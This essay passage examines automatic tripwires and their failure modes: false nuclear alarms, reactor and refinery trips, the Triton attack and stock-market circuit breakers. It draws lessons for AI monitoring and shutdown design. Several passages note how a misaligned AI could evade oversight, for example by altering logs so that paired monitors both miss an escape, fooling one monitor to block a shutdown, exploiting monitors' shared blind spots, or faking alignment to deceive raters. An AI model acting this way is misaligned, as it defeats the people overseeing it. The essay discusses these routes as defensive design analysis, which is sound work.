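NORAD then installed a program to catch the error and ran the equipment in the same configuration to reproduce it. The error came back on the afternoon of June 6. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the program did not identify it immediately. Strategic Air Command's screens showed 2,000 missiles, and crews started their engines again. NORAD rejected the warning within minutes, but Strategic Air Command did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false display.

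The chip became famous because it cost 46 cents. Brown reported in July that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence. Contractors still concluded that the chip was to blame. Podvig points out that random twos in the missile counts do not fully explain the 9,000 missiles shown in May or the six displayed at the Pentagon on June 6.

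### Five missiles on a Soviet screen, September 1983

Stanislav Petrov was a lieutenant colonel and software engineer who took regular shifts at the control center for Oko, the Soviet early-warning satellites. Oko had entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) recounts that during Petrov's night shift on September 26, 1983, Oko reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more.

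The usual explanation is that the satellite's sensors registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust. The system's designers were proud that computers rather than people assessed the signals, and the alarm went up the chain of command automatically. Petrov called his superiors and told them the alarm was false. He had learned to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, not five, and he did not trust the new satellites.

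The independent check was ground radar, which would have picked up any missiles minutes later. Petrov had to judge the warning before the radar could confirm or contradict it. The radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. No public log gives the length of the alarm to the minute, and nobody has reported that Soviet forces moved. One semi-official Russian history dates the episode to July.

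The story that Petrov personally prevented a nuclear war goes well beyond this evidence. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) notes that the story has been popular in Western media since 1993. Petrov could not launch anything, and at least three levels of command stood between him and the people who could. By Podvig's account, the leaders would have waited for explosions even if everyone in that chain had believed the alarm. But Petrov could not have known what his superiors would do if he confirmed the attack.

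### What an automatic response would have done

None of these warnings could trigger a launch automatically, so whether a tripwire would have fired depends on its rule. A tripwire might retaliate when the warning computers report at least 100 missiles for a full minute. It would have fired in November 1979, because the false data lasted three minutes. The six-second display in May 1980 and the five missiles reported to Petrov in 1983 would not have set it off. On June 3, 1980, it would probably have fired if it used the data shown at Strategic Air Command, but not if it used the data shown at NORAD.

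A rule that required satellites and radars to report the attack separately would not have triggered in any of the three cases, provided the reports arrived over separate lines. On June 3, 1980, the false report of 2,020 missiles was labelled as coming from NORAD's long-range radars. A program that checked only the labels on NORAD's messages could have counted the chip's errors as radar confirmation.

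Perimeter would not have fired in any of the three false alarms, because none came with nuclear explosions or a loss of contact with the General Staff. The drawback of such a cautious rule is that the system cannot act until the first bombs have landed.

Strategic Air Command had something close to a tripwire, except that a person had to pass on the alert. Before June 1980, its duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any sign of missile attack. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, explained to Carter that the instructions existed because the bombers were kept on the ground and had to be ready to leave before missiles arrived, even if a particular warning was unlikely to be real.

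The rule caused false trips on June 3 and June 6, but starting an engine is easy to reverse. The Air Force still changed the rule afterwards so that, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

### Safeguards that cause accidents

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, used these alarms in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* to argue that adding safeguards can make a system more dangerous. He saw the alarms as "normal accidents", failures that are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact quickly and unpredictably. A safeguard adds parts to such a system, and it can malfunction, make the system harder to understand, or fail together with what it protects. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan also thought defense officials were reluctant to learn from the alarms, because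 they blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of the system's design.

The false warnings of June 1980 fit this argument well. They travelled in messages meant to check that the lines were working. According to Senators Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but a command plane took off as a result. The attempt to find the fault then set off a second alert. Podvig finds the senators' explanation for the conference too generous. He thinks the officers were following their checklists even though the direct sensor data showed no attack, and suggests that the checklists needed an option for not trusting the display.

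The November alarm also fits Sagan's argument, because it began with a test of the warning software. The Soviet alarm supports him less. A new sensor gave a false reading, and there is no evidence that an added safeguard caused the mistake. Automating the assessment may have made the warning look more certain than it was, but Petrov and the ground radars were also extra layers of checking, and they helped.

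No false alarm has led to a launch, which is the obvious reply to Sagan. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" was the United States close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980, because people evaluated the data at every step and only people could order a response. An opinion article in Warrior Maven uses their report to argue that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated, noting that no alarm reached a missile attack conference. But GAO said in 1985 testimony that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions."

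The senators are right about how far these alarms went. In each American case, officers had good evidence within minutes that the warning was false, and starting bombers' engines is far short of sending the bombers to their targets. But we can infer little about the next alarm from the absence of a launch. If each threat assessment conference had carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, four in a row would still have ended safely about 96 percent of the time. The reason to think the risk was lower is what we know about the procedures.

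Timing also helped the procedures work. All three alarms came when nobody had strong reason to expect an attack that day, although relations in 1983 were very bad. Sagan asked what might have happened if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. Officers might then have seen real activity on their sensors that seemed to confirm the false warning, or been more willing to believe it.

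One side's precautions can also look to the other like preparations for an attack. In 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond, setting off a chain reaction. A Pentagon official would not rule it out and hoped that the Soviets had equally good safeguards. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already complained to Carter about the November alarm. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. It may have been, but the concern was still reasonable. If both countries had used automatic triggers, even a harmless precaution by one could have set off the other's.

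NORAD changed its line-check messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings, and added a display of what it was sending out. These changes addressed the known faults, but GAO found in 1985 that false events had not stopped. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Officers often had good reason to doubt a warning before they checked any equipment, because surprise nuclear attacks are very rare. A tripwire doesn't adjust for this rarity unless its designer builds it into the rule. The same problem arises with AI monitors, even very accurate ones.

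Suppose an AI company runs 1,000,000 sessions and one of them is dangerous. Its monitor catches 99 percent of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 safe ones. There are 999,999 safe sessions, so the monitor produces about 100 false alarms. It produces on average 0.99 true ones. The chance that any given alarm is true is therefore

0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1 percent.

If every alarm caused an automatic shutdown, there would be about 100 false shutdowns for each one that stopped a dangerous session. The monitor would still be useful, because it narrows a million sessions down to about a hundred, which people could investigate. But an engineer who sees 100 false alarms for each real one will soon be tempted to ignore the monitor, as Brown feared officers would ignore NORAD.

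A system could instead use two equally accurate monitors that make mistakes independently, and stop a session only if both flag it. Each monitor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging a safe session, so the chance that both do is 1 in 100 million, or 0.01 false alarms per million sessions. The chance of catching a dangerous session falls from 99 percent to about 98 percent (0.99 × 0.99). About 99 percent of the alarms would then be true.

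This improvement depends on the two monitors making independent errors. Suppose that 1 percent of the first monitor's false alarms come from a fault that always causes a false alarm in the second too. For example, both might read a log that sometimes records a routine backup as an escape attempt. That shared fault produces one false alarm per million sessions, 100 times as many as the independent errors, and the chance that an alarm is true drops from 99 percent to about 50 percent.

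| Monitors | False alarms per million sessions | True alarms per million sessions | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 100 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Two, fully independent | 0.01 | 0.98 | 99% |
| Two, 1% of false alarms shared | 1 | 0.98 | 49% |
| Two, 10% shared | 10 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Two, all shared | 100 | 0.98 | 1% |

If the monitors share all their false alarms, the second one adds no protection against them. More sophisticated monitors will not fix this common-cause failure if both still depend on the same bad log. Two monitors built from the same AI model could have a similar problem, because a session that causes an error in one is likely to cause an error in the other.

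Shared faults can also hide real danger. A misaligned AI that can alter the log could make both monitors miss an escape. Requiring both to agree also lets the AI prevent a shutdown by fooling only one of them. Process plants reduce this problem by letting, for example, any two of three sensors trigger a response.

The NORAD alarms show how independent systems can guard against false warnings. In June 1980 officers could compare the computer's messages with data that reached them directly from satellites and radars, which work on different physical principles. Afterwards NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon, the command posts also kept a telephone line open so that officers could override a false computer warning by talking to each other. An AI company could similarly check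 a monitor's reading of the logs against network traffic measured by separate equipment that the AI cannot alter.

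## Automatic trips in reactors and chemical plants

Engineers who design automatic shutdown systems for chemical plants and nuclear reactors can estimate how often a system will stop a plant when nothing is wrong and how often it will fail to stop one in an emergency. They have also learned, mostly from accidents, where those estimates go wrong.

### How a plant stops itself

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a pipeline in which a section rated for 139 bar feeds a section rated for only 48 bar. A control valve normally keeps the pressure down. If it fails and at least two of three pressure sensors read 48 bar, a small computer closes two shutdown valves, either of which can stop the flow alone. Nobody in the control room has to approve the shutdown.

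The safety equipment is separate from the equipment that runs the plant, so that one can fail without the other. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a storage tank with two systems: one controls the filling, and the other stops the tank from overflowing if the first breaks down. The second system may be needed in a real emergency less than once a year, so it can be broken for months before anyone finds out.

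Engineers count false trips and missed trips separately because the same change can make one rarer and the other more common. For example, adding a second shutdown valve in series on a pipeline makes a missed trip less likely, because both valves would have to stick open, but makes a false trip more likely, because either valve could close by mistake.

The process industry's safety standard requires designers to state how many false trips they will accept. According to Ye, many safety engineers neglect this number because they are preoccupied with missed trips, and the standards give no formula for calculating it.

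### One sensor, two sensors or three

Suppose each sensor develops a dangerous hidden fault once in 50 years on average, so the fault rate λ is 0.02 per year. Technicians test each sensor once a year, so the time between tests, T, is one year.

With one sensor, a fault that appears between tests goes unnoticed for half a year on average. The chance that the sensor is dead when an emergency comes is therefore

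λT / 2 = 0.01.

With two sensors, either of which can trip the plant, both must be dead for the trip to fail. At a time t after the last test, the chance of this is about (λt)². Averaged over the year, it comes to

(λT)² / 3 ≈ 0.00013.

With three sensors, of which two must agree, any two dead sensors are enough to prevent a trip. There are three such pairs, so the chance is three times as high:

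(λT)² = 0.0004.

False trips work differently, because a sensor that wrongly reports danger gets noticed and repaired quickly. Suppose each sensor does this s = 0.1 times a year and a repair takes R = 8 hours, or about 0.0009 years. One sensor causes s = 0.1 false trips a year. Two sensors that can each trip the plant cause 2s = 0.2. With two-out-of-three voting, one of the three sensors must give a false reading, and then one of the other two must do the same before the repair is finished. This happens

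3s × 2s × R = 6s²R ≈ 0.00006

times a year, or about once in 18,000 years.

The refining magazine PTQ (2024) gives the same three chances of a missed trip, along with a warning not to use such simple formulas for real calculations. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (61508 Association, 2024) sets out the international standard's own formulas, which also allow for repair time and for faults that the equipment detects in itself.

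Two-out-of-three voting misses three times as many emergencies as two sensors that can each trip the plant, but it almost eliminates false trips. Both estimates assume that the sensors fail independently.

### Faults that sensors share

Three sensors from the same factory can have the same defect, and a technician who calibrates one wrongly will probably calibrate all three wrongly. Engineers usually allow for this by assuming that a fixed fraction of faults, called β, disables every sensor at once.

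If β is 5 percent, the chance of a missed trip with two-out-of-three voting becomes

((1 − β)λT)² + βλT / 2 = 0.00036 + 0.0005 = 0.00086.

The first term is the chance that two sensors fail separately, and the second is the chance that a shared fault disables all three. The shared faults now cause more than half of the missed trips. For false trips the change is far more dramatic:

6((1 − β)s)²R + βs = 0.00005 + 0.005 ≈ 0.005 a year.

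The plant can now expect a false trip about every 200 years instead of every 18,000, and shared faults cause 99 percent of them.

| Rule for tripping | Missed trips per emergency, independent faults | Missed trips, 5% shared | False trips a year, independent faults | False trips a year, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Either of two | 0.00013 | 0.00062 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
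| Both of two | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00002 | 0.005 |
| Two of three | 0.0004 | 0.00086 | 0.00006 | 0.005 |

*Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) doubles the shared term for two-out-of-three voting, which would raise it to 0.001 and make shared faults dominate even more. Testing twice as often cuts the independent term to a quarter but the shared term only to half. The pairs of AI monitors in the base-rate calculation were also vulnerable to shared faults.

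The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had a common-cause failure of this kind in 1983. The reactor had two circuit breakers in series, and opening either one would have shut it down. On February 25, during startup, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system correctly sent a trip signal, but both breakers stuck closed. According to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, operators shut down the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later.

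The NRC's *Issue 75*, a review by the American nuclear regulator, attributes the failures to poor maintenance, which had left the same part in both breakers badly worn. The regulator had already warned plants about closely related problems in 1977 and 1979. The two breakers at Salem stuck at the same time twice in four days, which would have been very unlikely if they had failed independently.

Nobody noticed the automatic trip's first failure, on February 22, because the operators also stopped the reactor by hand and the plant shut down as it should have. The company discovered the failure only on February 26, when it re-examined a computer printout after questions from NRC staff. A failed trip can be very hard to detect if someone stops the machine in time.

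The manual trip worked because it used a different mechanism to open the same breakers. According to an NRC analysis, the plant's protection system was later rewired to use that mechanism automatically as well. The regulator's task force also wanted reactors of this make to have a separate shutdown system, built differently. The minutes of an NRC (1983) advisory meeting record W. Kerr asking how this fix would address the problem, since the task force had blamed poor maintenance and management. His question was a good one, because different hardware protects against a shared design flaw but not against managers who neglect both systems.

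### Why people switch protection off

The voting formulas don't account for a plant's staff, who can defeat all three sensors with one bypass. Ye warns that frequent false trips undermine operators' trust in a safety system and may lead them to bypass it, temporarily or permanently. A false trip also forces a restart, which gives people more chances to make mistakes.

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010) reports that Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told investigators the fire and gas alarm had been set to "inhibited" for a year so that false alarms would not wake the crew. Williams had complained to supervisors, who replied that the orders were to leave it that way.

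Transocean, the rig's owner, disputed this account and released statements from crew members who said they had heard alarms, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But a Coast Guard admiral later told Congress that the investigation had found bypassed gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *JIT found possible operating lapses on Macondo rig, panel told* (2011). The Coast Guard report, quoted in gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, also criticized the crew's training in when and how to shut down. Although the bypasses did not cause the blowout, they removed a chance to keep the escaping gas from exploding and left that task to an unprepared crew.

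People also bypass protection for reasons other than false alarms. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) cites an industry guide that also lists maintenance, troubleshooting, higher production and convenience. Often someone means to restore the protection but forgets, or the shift changes and the next crew doesn't know it is bypassed.

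In May 2018, operators at the Kuraray plant in Texas were starting up a reactor after scheduled maintenance when a transfer to other equipment stalled because someone had left a valve closed. While looking for the problem, they disabled an interlock, an automatic safeguard that would have cooled the reactor if its pressure rose too high, and then continued the startup without restoring it. The pressure rose, and the emergency relief system released ethylene into an area where contractors were welding. The ethylene caught fire, injuring 23 workers.

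Kuraray had made matters worse by removing the reactor's low-temperature alarms in an effort to reduce unnecessary alarms at the plant. Its staff took eight hours to notice that the reactor was abnormally cold, the first sign of the trouble that led to the fire. Companies try to remove alarms they don't need because operators can't respond to too many at once. Before an explosion at a Texaco refinery in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in less than 11 minutes.

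Other bypasses have killed people. In 2004, at a Formosa Plastics plant in Illinois, someone bypassed the interlock on a valve at the bottom of a reactor and opened it while the reactor was full, hot and under pressure. The explosion killed five workers. In 2008, workers at a Bayer pesticide plant in West Virginia were rushing to restart a unit when a tank exploded and killed two of them. Claims Journal (2011) reports that investigators found Bayer had bypassed safety devices and departed from its written startup procedures.

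Neither account gives false trips as the reason for the bypass, and Kuraray's operators were troubleshooting. Even a perfectly accurate trigger could therefore be switched off. But two of these accidents happened during startup, and every false trip adds another startup.

The industry guide accepts bypasses because maintenance would be impossible without them, but recommends that technical staff and managers approve each one, that it expire after a set time, and that operators be able to see a list of everything currently disabled. An AI company could use the same rules for its monitors. If an engineer silenced a noisy monitor overnight, the morning staff would then know it was off.

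### What Chernobyl's operators had disabled

Chernobyl is the most famous case of operators disabling safety systems before an accident, though its lesson is somewhat different from what people once thought. The reactor in Unit 4 exploded on April 26, 1986, while staff were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could keep the cooling pumps running until the backup diesel generators started.

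In August 1986, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators were almost entirely to blame for the Chernobyl accident. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, found their account plausible. It wrote that three protections had been disabled, and that one of them would have saved the reactor. The group revised much of this in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), drawing on two new Soviet inquiries.

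The first protection was the emergency cooling system. According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, workers had removed the pump fuses and chained and padlocked the valves shut, apparently because they feared that a false trip would send cold water into the hot core and damage it. The test plan called for this, and the chief engineer had approved it. The IAEA group concluded that disabling the system did not affect the accident, but criticized the plant for running at half power for about 11 hours without emergency cooling.

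The second was a trip that would have shut down the reactor when both turbines stopped. The operators blocked it so they could repeat the test if necessary. The later inquiries found that the plant's rules required the block at such low power, although in 1986 it had looked like the fatal error. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the block probably only delayed the accident by 39 seconds.

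The third was a trip for low water in the steam drums. The operators had changed it, but another trip, set for a lower water level, worked throughout.

The turbine trip probably wouldn't have saved the reactor, because the emergency shutdown was itself dangerous. Each control rod had graphite hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons, with water beneath the graphite. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the nuclear reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

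The operators had raised almost all the rods, which made this effect as bad as it could be. The IAEA group thought inserting them was probably a decisive factor in the explosion, though it could not be certain what started the surge in power. Engineers had discovered the problem at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief designer told other plants about it and promised changes, but never made them.

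The group still held the operators responsible for serious mistakes. When they could not reach the planned 700 megawatts, they changed the procedure on the spot and ran the test at 200. They also left too few rods in the core, which broke an important rule. Yet the computer that calculated the rod margin took 10 to 15 minutes for each result and stood about 50 meters from the control desk. Its result was not connected to any automatic trip, although the plant had trips for several conditions that turned out to matter much less that night.

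In Nuclear Engineering International, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, Anatoly Dyatlov, disputed parts of the group's revised account and blamed only the reactor's designers. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the 1992 findings support much of it.

An AI company could repeat the designers' mistake if it tested its shutdown only under calm conditions. The shutdown has to work in whatever state the system is in when someone needs it, which may be one that nobody planned for.

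### The trip that exposed the Triton attack

These failures were all accidental, but in 2017 attackers targeted a refinery's safety system. The British government said the refinery was in Saudi Arabia, and Hart Energy notes that earlier reports had identified it as Petro Rabigh, a huge complex on the Red Sea.

The attackers installed malware, later named Triton, on the controllers meant to shut down the plant in an emergency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment that alleges they designed it to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. The indictment charges an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. No court has tested these allegations.

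The attack failed because the software caused a fault, and the controllers responded by shutting down the plant. E&E News reports that this first happened on a Saturday in June. Specialists from Schneider Electric, which made the controller, tested it on site and took it back to their laboratory. They found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted.

On the evening of August 4, two emergency shutdown systems tripped again. The engineers on duty saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. This time investigators looked more widely and found Triton, along with other malicious software. At least six safety controllers were affected, and the plant stayed down for more than a week. An investigator said the worst case would have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide or an explosion.

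*Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), an American defense document, also credits the safe shutdown with starting the inquiry that uncovered the attack. The controllers shut the plant down when they detected an internal fault, just as a dead line can count as an alarm. A design that kept the plant running through such faults would have caused fewer false trips, but the attackers might then have stayed hidden until a real emergency.

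The June trip was the only sign that someone had tampered with the safety system, but the engineers had little reason to suspect this at the time. A trip with no visible cause looks like a false trip, and the natural response is to replace the part and restart. This delayed the discovery of Triton by about two months. After Salem, the NRC had required reactor operators to analyse every unplanned shutdown and determine when they could safely restart. A similar rule would not have guaranteed that anyone found Triton in June, since specialists did look. Still, an unexplained trip deserves more suspicion when the system being monitored has a motive to interfere with its safeguards, as a misaligned AI would.

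Triton also shows a limit of the voting formulas, which assume that faults occur at random and that a small, steady fraction of them affects several sensors at once. An attacker who can reach one controller can probably reach the rest. At Petro Rabigh, the investigators concluded that the attackers had also broken into the ordinary control system, so they could have caused an emergency and blocked the response to it. Nobody could have predicted this from records of broken sensors. The FBI warned in March 2022 that the same institute was still targeting energy companies.

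### Whether AI safeguards fail together

AI companies increasingly describe their safety work as defense in depth, in which several imperfect protections back each other up. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) ask whether those protections would fail at the same time.

They give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times, but if they are perfectly correlated, this happens 10 percent of the time and nine of the safeguards add no protection.

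The engineers' method for shared faults can estimate the risk when safeguards are neither fully independent nor certain to fail together. If each safeguard has a 0.1 chance of failing and 5 percent of its failures affect all ten, the chance of total failure is about 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or one in 200. That is much lower than the one in ten expected if every failure were shared, but 50 million times higher than if failures were independent. An AI company that multiplies ten small numbers together could be far too confident even if each number is right.

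Dung and Mai compare seven methods of making an AI safe with seven conditions under which a method might fail. Three of the methods fit easily into how companies already train models: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. They judge that five of the seven conditions threaten all three. For example, a model that learns early in training to pretend to be aligned could deceive human raters, AI raters and a weaker supervisor.

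Dung and Mai see more promise in combining two less similar methods. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and each has reason to expose the other's deception. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Debate would be vulnerable if the two AIs secretly cooperated. Representation engineering doesn't have that weakness, but it is more vulnerable to early deception. Dung and Mai's table also marks both methods as vulnerable if a model behaves well in training and then badly in new situations. Only one of the seven methods avoids this problem, a proposed "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. They expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models, so companies would have little incentive to use it.

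Dung and Mai base their ratings on argument rather than experiments, and they call their analysis exploratory. AI has no equivalent of the maintenance records that engineers use to estimate how many faults are shared. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, so their results don't show how often an AI monitor and a shutdown trigger would fail together. The reasoning about shared faults still applies to AI. For example, an AI system built from the same model as its monitors may be able to identify the blind spots they share.

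Dung and Mai recommend prioritizing methods that don't fail in the same way as the others, often even over more reliable ones. For a data center, that could mean adding a simple dead-man's switch instead of a second sophisticated monitor. Kerr's question about Salem would still apply, because the same engineer may maintain both.

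## Trading halts and the rush they can cause

Stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices reach a set threshold. The people and trading programs there know the threshold and can act before prices reach it, whereas the pressure in a pipeline rises at the same rate wherever its shutdown valve is set.

A market-wide halt, or circuit breaker, suspends trading in all shares when an index moves by a set amount. American exchanges adopted the first one in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent in a day. China introduced its own version in 2016 and dropped it after four trading days.

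### Four days in January 2016

China's market regulator announced its rule after a crash in which the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, lost 45 percent in three months. If the index rose or fell 5 percent from the previous day's close, trading would stop for 15 minutes. At 7 percent it would stop for the rest of the day.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that the index reached the 5 percent threshold at 1:12 p.m. on Monday, January 4, the rule's first trading day. Trading resumed at 1:27, and by 1:33 the index was down 7 percent and the market had closed for the day.

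On Thursday it happened much faster. The market opened at 9:30 a.m., halted at 9:42 and reopened at 9:57. HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) puts the final suspension at 9:58. The World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016) counts 14 minutes of trading, reportedly the shortest trading day recorded in China.

China's regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. Its spokesman, quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but conceded that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect."

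Investors also had other reasons to sell. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) describes a ban on share sales by large shareholders that was about to expire. Some analysts expected these shareholders to sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares.

The first threshold was also well within the range of the market's recent moves. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, the rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer.

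### How a halt can bring itself about

Economists call the rush to sell before a trading halt the magnet effect, which Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described in 1994. Someone who has to sell a lot of shares would normally spread the sales out, but if trading might halt before they finish, it is safer to sell everything now. When many people do this, they push the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt.

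*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) showed that this rush can happen without panic or poor information. In its model, two groups of investors disagree about how fast a stock's dividend will grow. The optimists borrow to buy more of the stock. While the market is open, they can sell shares to repay their debts if bad news comes. Once it closes, they can't sell, and bad news could ruin them. They must therefore pay off their debts by the time trading stops, by selling shares to the pessimists at a price the pessimists will accept.

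Suppose the optimists think the stock is worth $100, the pessimists think it is worth $90, and the optimists have 90 percent of the wealth. In an open market the price is about $99, roughly the average of the two values weighted by wealth. When trading stops, the price has to be the pessimists' $90, even though they have only a tenth of the wealth. Optimists who see this coming reduce their borrowing early. The price then falls and swings more as it nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely.

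If the two groups were equally rich, the open-market price would be about $95 and the halt would lower it by only $5. The halt therefore lowers the price more when there are few pessimists, which surprised the economists.

The model also implies that anyone who chooses a halt's threshold using price records from before the halt existed will underestimate how often trading will stop, so even BOFIT's count of 20 may be too low. An AI company could make the same mistake if it chose a tripwire's threshold using logs recorded before its models had information about the tripwire.

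### What traders did near the threshold

Jian and colleagues tested for a magnet effect in China with minute-by-minute prices of index futures, contracts that track the index. They found no general acceleration toward the 5 percent threshold. Even when the index was less than one percentage point above it, the price of the main contract was about as likely to rise as to fall in the next minute. Ordinary volatility did not increase near the threshold either.

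Sudden jumps in price did become more common. The main contract had 13 jumps in 2,700 minutes before the rule took effect and 10 in 624 minutes afterwards, so the rate more than tripled. Each percentage point closer to the threshold raised the chance of a jump in a given minute by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1.6 percent. Jian and colleagues found no such link in a period when the index fell far enough to have caused a halt but no breaker was in force. This makes it less likely that large falls alone explain the link. Still, ten jumps in four days is a very small sample, and the link was not significant for one of the three contracts they studied.

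In the United States, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) tested the published version of the model on much more data: trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. The model predicts all of this, but prices also tend to swing more on very bad days whether or not a halt is near.

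Some halts apply to a single futures contract after a sudden move in its price. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, studied halts of this kind that came right after economic announcements. They found that prices tended to overshoot, and they warn that simple, transparent rules can create bad incentives. A secret threshold would avoid some of these problems, but traders could not plan around it, and a secret tripwire cannot deter an AI.

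### The American halts of March 2020

The best argument for a halt is that markets can have something like a bank run, in which people sell mainly because they expect others to. A halt gives investors time to find out what has happened and buyers time to appear. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, describe halts as the standard tool against such runs, but add that the best design for a halt is often unclear.

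The current American rule stops trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent, for another 15 minutes at 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent. The index crossed the 7 percent threshold on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The exchanges reviewed these halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Day in March 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point that day |
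|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% |

The exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market and that neither the 7 nor the 13 percent threshold had drawn prices toward it. On March 16 the index fell to within a percentage point of the 13 percent threshold and then turned back up, which is fair evidence that this threshold did not pull prices strongly.

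Three of the four days are poor tests of the 7 percent threshold, because selling had built up overnight and the halt came within six minutes of the opening. On March 16 it came one second after the opening, before most of the index's stocks had started trading. March 18 is a better test, since the market had been falling for about two hours. In the last minutes before that halt, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was close to January's level for most types of stock, so traders did not seem to be withdrawing.

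Other studies also favour the halts. WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the market stopped. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that volatility rose right after trading resumed, but that the halts encouraged buying of the stocks that had fallen most. But Chen told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. Exchanges have an interest in defending their own rules, but the studies give little sign of the rush seen in China.

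The design of the two rules probably explains much of this difference. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, and the second one ended trading for the day. Anyone who still held shares when trading resumed after the first halt had good reason to fear being unable to sell until the next morning. In America the second threshold was six points below the first, and reaching it would have stopped trading for only 15 minutes.

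American exchanges had made the same mistake, with much the same design, 18 years before China. On October 27, 1997, they halted trading for half an hour when the Dow was down about 4.5 percent. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and by 3:30 the Dow had fallen far enough to close the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, decided that the thresholds were too low, and the exchanges more than doubled the first one. According to the MWCB Working Group, people also blamed the selling after the first halt on the short distance between the thresholds and on the early close.

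Chen goes further and recommends looking for direct evidence that trading has become disorderly, rather than relying on price alone. A market can fall 7 percent in an orderly way because the news is terrible.

### Hundreds of halts in one morning

A market-wide halt can also miss a crisis. In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes. The halt required a 10 percent fall, so it did not trigger. Regulators responded by lowering the market-wide thresholds and adding a separate halt for each security, which pauses trading for five minutes if the price leaves a set band.

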